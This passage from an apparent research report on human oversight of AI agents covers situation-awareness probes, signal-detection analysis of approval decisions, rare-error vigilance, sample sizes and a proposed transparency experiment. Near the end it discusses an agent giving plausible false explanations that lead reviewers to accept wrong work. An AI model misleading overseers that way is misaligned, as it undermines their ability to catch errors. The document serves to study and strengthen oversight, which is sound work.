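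The Brier score can measure how well calibrated people's confidence is. In the ledger study, it improved from 0.210 with the short description to 0.143 with the ledger, but participants' average workload score rose from 27.3 to 43.0. A team that measured only calibration or only workload would misjudge the ledger.

### Why ratings cannot stand in for detection

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared coding agents by user satisfaction and found, for example, a difference of 5.86% between two versions of Claude. Such figures help a vendor find out what users like, but they don't reflect errors that users miss, since someone who doesn't notice that the code is broken may still rate it highly.

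Trust ratings are a poor substitute too, as the convoy experiment showed, and so are people's ratings of their own situation awareness. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, reviewed 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies. Most studies that compared self-ratings with people's answers to factual questions found no significant correlation. One explanation is that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload. Task results can also influence them, because people who did well may assume they understood the situation.

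### Freezing the screen to ask questions

Moens and colleagues recommend the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Selkowitz's group used with the supply robot. Researchers pause the task at unpredictable moments, hide the display and question the participants. They then compare the answers with those of experts who know the full situation.

Good questions are relevant to the person's job and have answers that are plainly right or wrong, according to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*. Researchers usually derive them from a goal-directed task analysis, as *Do team and task performance improve after training situation awareness?* did for intensive-care teams. For the shop, the migration table could supply questions like these:

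| SAT level | Question during a freeze | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: goals, status, actions | Is the agent connected to the copy or to the live database? | The harness's log |
| Level 2: reasons | What rule does the agent's script apply to an order with no date? | The script |
| Level 3: projected outcomes | If the next command runs, how many orders will disappear? | A trial on a copy |
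| Uncertainty | Which effect of the next command could the trial not test? | The record of the trial |

Level 2 questions need particular care when the agent is a language model. "Why did the agent choose 1 January 1970?" is a poor question because nobody knows the true answer, and a participant who repeated the agent's explanation would get a point for believing it. Researchers can instead ask which rule a script applies, or which recorded fact supports a stated reason.

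The timing and scoring of the questions also matter. *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness* describes a flight simulation that froze six times for a total of 38 questions, which participants turned away from the instruments to answer. The freezes came at fixed points, and the researchers added all the answers into one score. Random timing makes it harder to prepare for the questions, and a single score can hide the fact that a display improves perception but not projection.

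One meta-analysis that Moens and colleagues include found that SAGAT detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used the method as intended. These rates may overstate how reliably SAGAT detects differences, since studies that find none are often harder to publish.

SAGAT suits someone who watches an agent live better than someone who reviews its work afterwards. It hides the screen and tests what people remember, which is an odd test for a reviewer who can look things up. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the screen visible and also measures how quickly people answer. However, it detected expected differences in only 64% of studies, and its scores correlate with workload.

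Neither method should replace planted errors, because decisions can improve even when comprehension scores do not, as in the convoy experiment. Researchers should also ask the questions in separate runs from the ones that measure detection, because participants who were asked about orders with no date would know where to look.

### Better judgement or more refusals

Signal detection theory treats sensitivity, the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, separately from the readiness to deny requests. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) recommends the theory for studying human oversight.

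For approval prompts, a hit is the denial of an unsafe request and a false alarm is the denial of a legitimate one. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the formulas, as Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give them, are:

Sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

Criterion: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. A d′ of 0 means people deny safe and unsafe requests equally often. c is positive when they lean towards approving and negative when they lean towards denying.

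With the ledger, people denied 91 of 120 unsafe requests (75.8%) and 17 of 120 legitimate ones (14.2%):

d′ = 0.701 − (−1.073) = 1.77

c = −0.5 × (0.701 − 1.073) = 0.19

With the short description, they denied 54 unsafe requests (45.0%) and 10 legitimate ones (8.3%):

d′ = −0.126 − (−1.383) = 1.26

c = −0.5 × (−0.126 − 1.383) = 0.75

| Display | Unsafe requests denied | Legitimate requests denied | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
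|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact file, recipient and other inputs | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Instruction and chronological log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

With the ledger, people became better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, but also readier to deny requests in general. If they had kept the criterion for denial they used with the short description, they would have denied about 55% of the unsafe requests instead of 76%. More than half of the improvement therefore depended on the change in criterion. This change may be welcome where a wrong approval is far worse than a second look, but it is different from understanding the requests better.

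These calculations pool everyone's answers and ignore that each person gave 12 of them. Even if all the answers were independent, a rough 95% interval between the first and last displays would run from about 0 to 1.1 for the gain in d′ and from 0.3 to 0.8 for the fall in c. The evidence for greater readiness to deny is therefore stronger than the evidence for better judgement.

Benk and Miller's own experiment shows how measuring only accuracy can miss such a shift. They asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some participants saw an AI recommendation, which was right 70% of the time. Recommendations lowered people's criterion, the amount of evidence they needed to accept a theme, and recommendations with explanations and uncertainty cues lowered it most. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the displays. People who knew more about the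 task had higher sensitivity, but knowledge did not affect their criterion. The participants were laypeople solving word puzzles, so the result may not apply to professional reviewers.

### When unsafe requests are rare

Half of the requests in the ledger study were unsafe. Suppose that only 1 in 200 is unsafe in real use and that people keep the same rates with the ledger. In 10,000 requests, they would see 50 unsafe ones and deny about 38. They would also deny about 1,410 of the 9,950 legitimate requests:

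Share of denials that are correct = 38 / (38 + 1,410) = 2.6%

In the study, 84% of denials with the ledger were correct. At the lower rate of unsafe requests, only 2.6% would be correct, which means about 37 needless denials for every useful one. The short description would also give 2.6%, because it leads to both fewer correct denials and fewer needless ones. The ledger would catch more unsafe requests, 38 instead of about 23.

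But they would probably not keep the same rates. Psychologists have found that people searching images for a target miss it more often when it is rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

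*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but rarity had no consistent effect on sensitivity. If the same happened with the ledger, d′ might stay at 1.77 while c rose from 0.19 to, say, 1. People would then deny only 45% of unsafe requests, down from 76%. They would also deny only 3% of legitimate requests, and about 7% of their denials would be correct.

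The size of the shift for agent supervisors is uncertain. It was larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they were right, and supervisors seldom get such quick feedback. In some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback, rarity has had the opposite effect, and people began to count more borderline items as targets. Judging an approval prompt is closer to sorting, while looking for an invented date in a long trace is closer to searching. Caruso and colleagues also found signs that small studies with large effects were more likely to be published.

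People may also miss rare unsafe requests because their attention lapses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. This is a problem of vigilance, the ability to stay attentive during long periods when little happens. Anthropic's testers, who refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, may have had the same difficulty. The ledger study's detection rates may be higher than those in everyday use, because a 20-minute session in which every second request is unsafe gives people little time to become bored and frequent reminders to look closely.

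A fully realistic test would take 11 hours per person. Unsafe requests would appear at a rate of 1 in 200, so showing each person six of them would require 1,200 requests, at the ledger's median of 33 seconds each. A rate of 1 in 20 would require 120 requests and a little over an hour. Researchers could test one group at that rate and another at 1 in 2, which would at least show how quickly detection falls as unsafe requests become rarer.

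Planting extra errors in everyday work would help a company measure detection, but may not improve it much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses. The only one that worked, adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each scan.

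### How many people a test needs

The ledger study's uncertainty can show what a similar study would be able to detect. Its 95% interval for the difference between the ledger and the log ran from −19.7 to 3.8 percentage points. Treating this as an ordinary confidence interval gives the standard error, which measures how much the result would vary from one sample to another:

Standard error = (19.7 + 3.8) / (2 × 1.96) = 6.0 points

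For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

Smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × 6.0 = 16.8 points

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of people, so the same calculation works for other group sizes.

| People per display, with six unsafe requests each | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection |
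|---|---|
| 12 | 22 points |
| 20 | 17 points |
| 90 | 8 points |

The ledger study estimated a difference of 7.9 points. It needed about 90 people per display to detect a difference of that size, but it had only 20, so an inconclusive result would be expected even if the ledger helped by that much.

More planted errors per person also make a test more precise. The third Microsoft study removed some of the variation between people by giving everyone both displays, but it had only 24 judgements of wrong answers per display. Even if these judgements were independent, the difference between the displays would have had to be about 40 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The new display could therefore have helped people catch noticeably more errors without the study detecting the improvement.

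A test has to be large enough to measure what happens when the agent is wrong. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that a meta-analysis of earlier automation research by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency had a large effect on accuracy, which may tempt a team to use small groups. But the same meta-analysis, of 89 experiments, also found a possible increase in over-reliance when the system was wrong, according to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*.

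### An experiment that separates the SAT levels

No published experiment appears to have added the SAT levels one at a time for a language-model agent. The closest designs come from other kinds of automation. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes the model as cumulative displays for people managing uncrewed vehicles, starting with Level 1, then adding Level 2 and then Level 3. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* compared Level 1 with all three levels together, so it cannot separate the effect of adding Level 2 from that of adding Level 3. Daronnat and colleagues tested the levels separately, but with an agent that aimed at missiles. Li and colleagues suggest ways to measure the effect of each level, including SAGAT, but did not run an experiment.

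A cumulative series has a weakness too. It shows what projected outcomes add for people who already see reasons, but not whether projections would be enough on their own. Four displays can answer both questions:

| Display | Status and actions (Level 1) | Reasons (Level 2) | Projected outcomes (Level 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | No | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes |

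The effect of reasons is the average result for B and D minus the average for A and C. The effect of projections is the average for C and D minus the average for A and B. Uncertainty is best left for a second experiment, because adding it as another yes-or-no choice would double the number of displays to eight.

The experiment varies which facts each display shows on its main screen, so every participant should be able to open the same full trace, which contains the evidence for every planted error. Display A should also include extra status details to make it about as long as the others. Otherwise, a difference in supervision between displays could result from the amount of text.

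Each person would judge six correct runs and six wrong ones in random order. Two of the wrong runs would contain an error that Level 1 should reveal, such as a connection to the live database. Two would depend on a bad reason, such as treating inactive customers as test accounts. The other two would have a harmful consequence, such as deleting orders along with accounts. If the levels work as the SAT model suggests, displaying reasons should help most with the runs that depend on a bad reason, and displaying projections should help most with those that have a harmful consequence. If a display raises detection of all three kinds equally and also increases rejections of correct runs, it has probably just made people more suspicious.

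If people's results vary as much as they did in the ledger study, a study with 180 participants, 45 per display, could detect an 8-point effect of either reasons or projections. Each comparison would use all 180 people, 90 who see the feature and 90 who don't. Testing whether reasons help more when projections are also present would take about four times as many people for a difference of the same size. Comparisons between the three kinds of error would also be less precise.

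The analysis should calculate sensitivity and criterion while allowing for differences between people. Someone who rejects all six wrong runs has a hit rate of 100%, for which Z is infinite. In such cases, Caruso and colleagues replace 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of runs. For six runs, this gives 11/12, or about 92%.

One more wrong run could test the risk specific to language models, which is that a plausible but false explanation leads people to accept wrong work. Half of the people who see reasons would get an accurate one for this run, and the other half a plausible false one. If people given the false reason accepted the run more often than those who saw no reason, the explanation would have done harm. With 45 people given the false reason and 90 given none, only a difference of at least about 25 percentage points would be likely to show up, so detecting a smaller harm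 would need a separate study.
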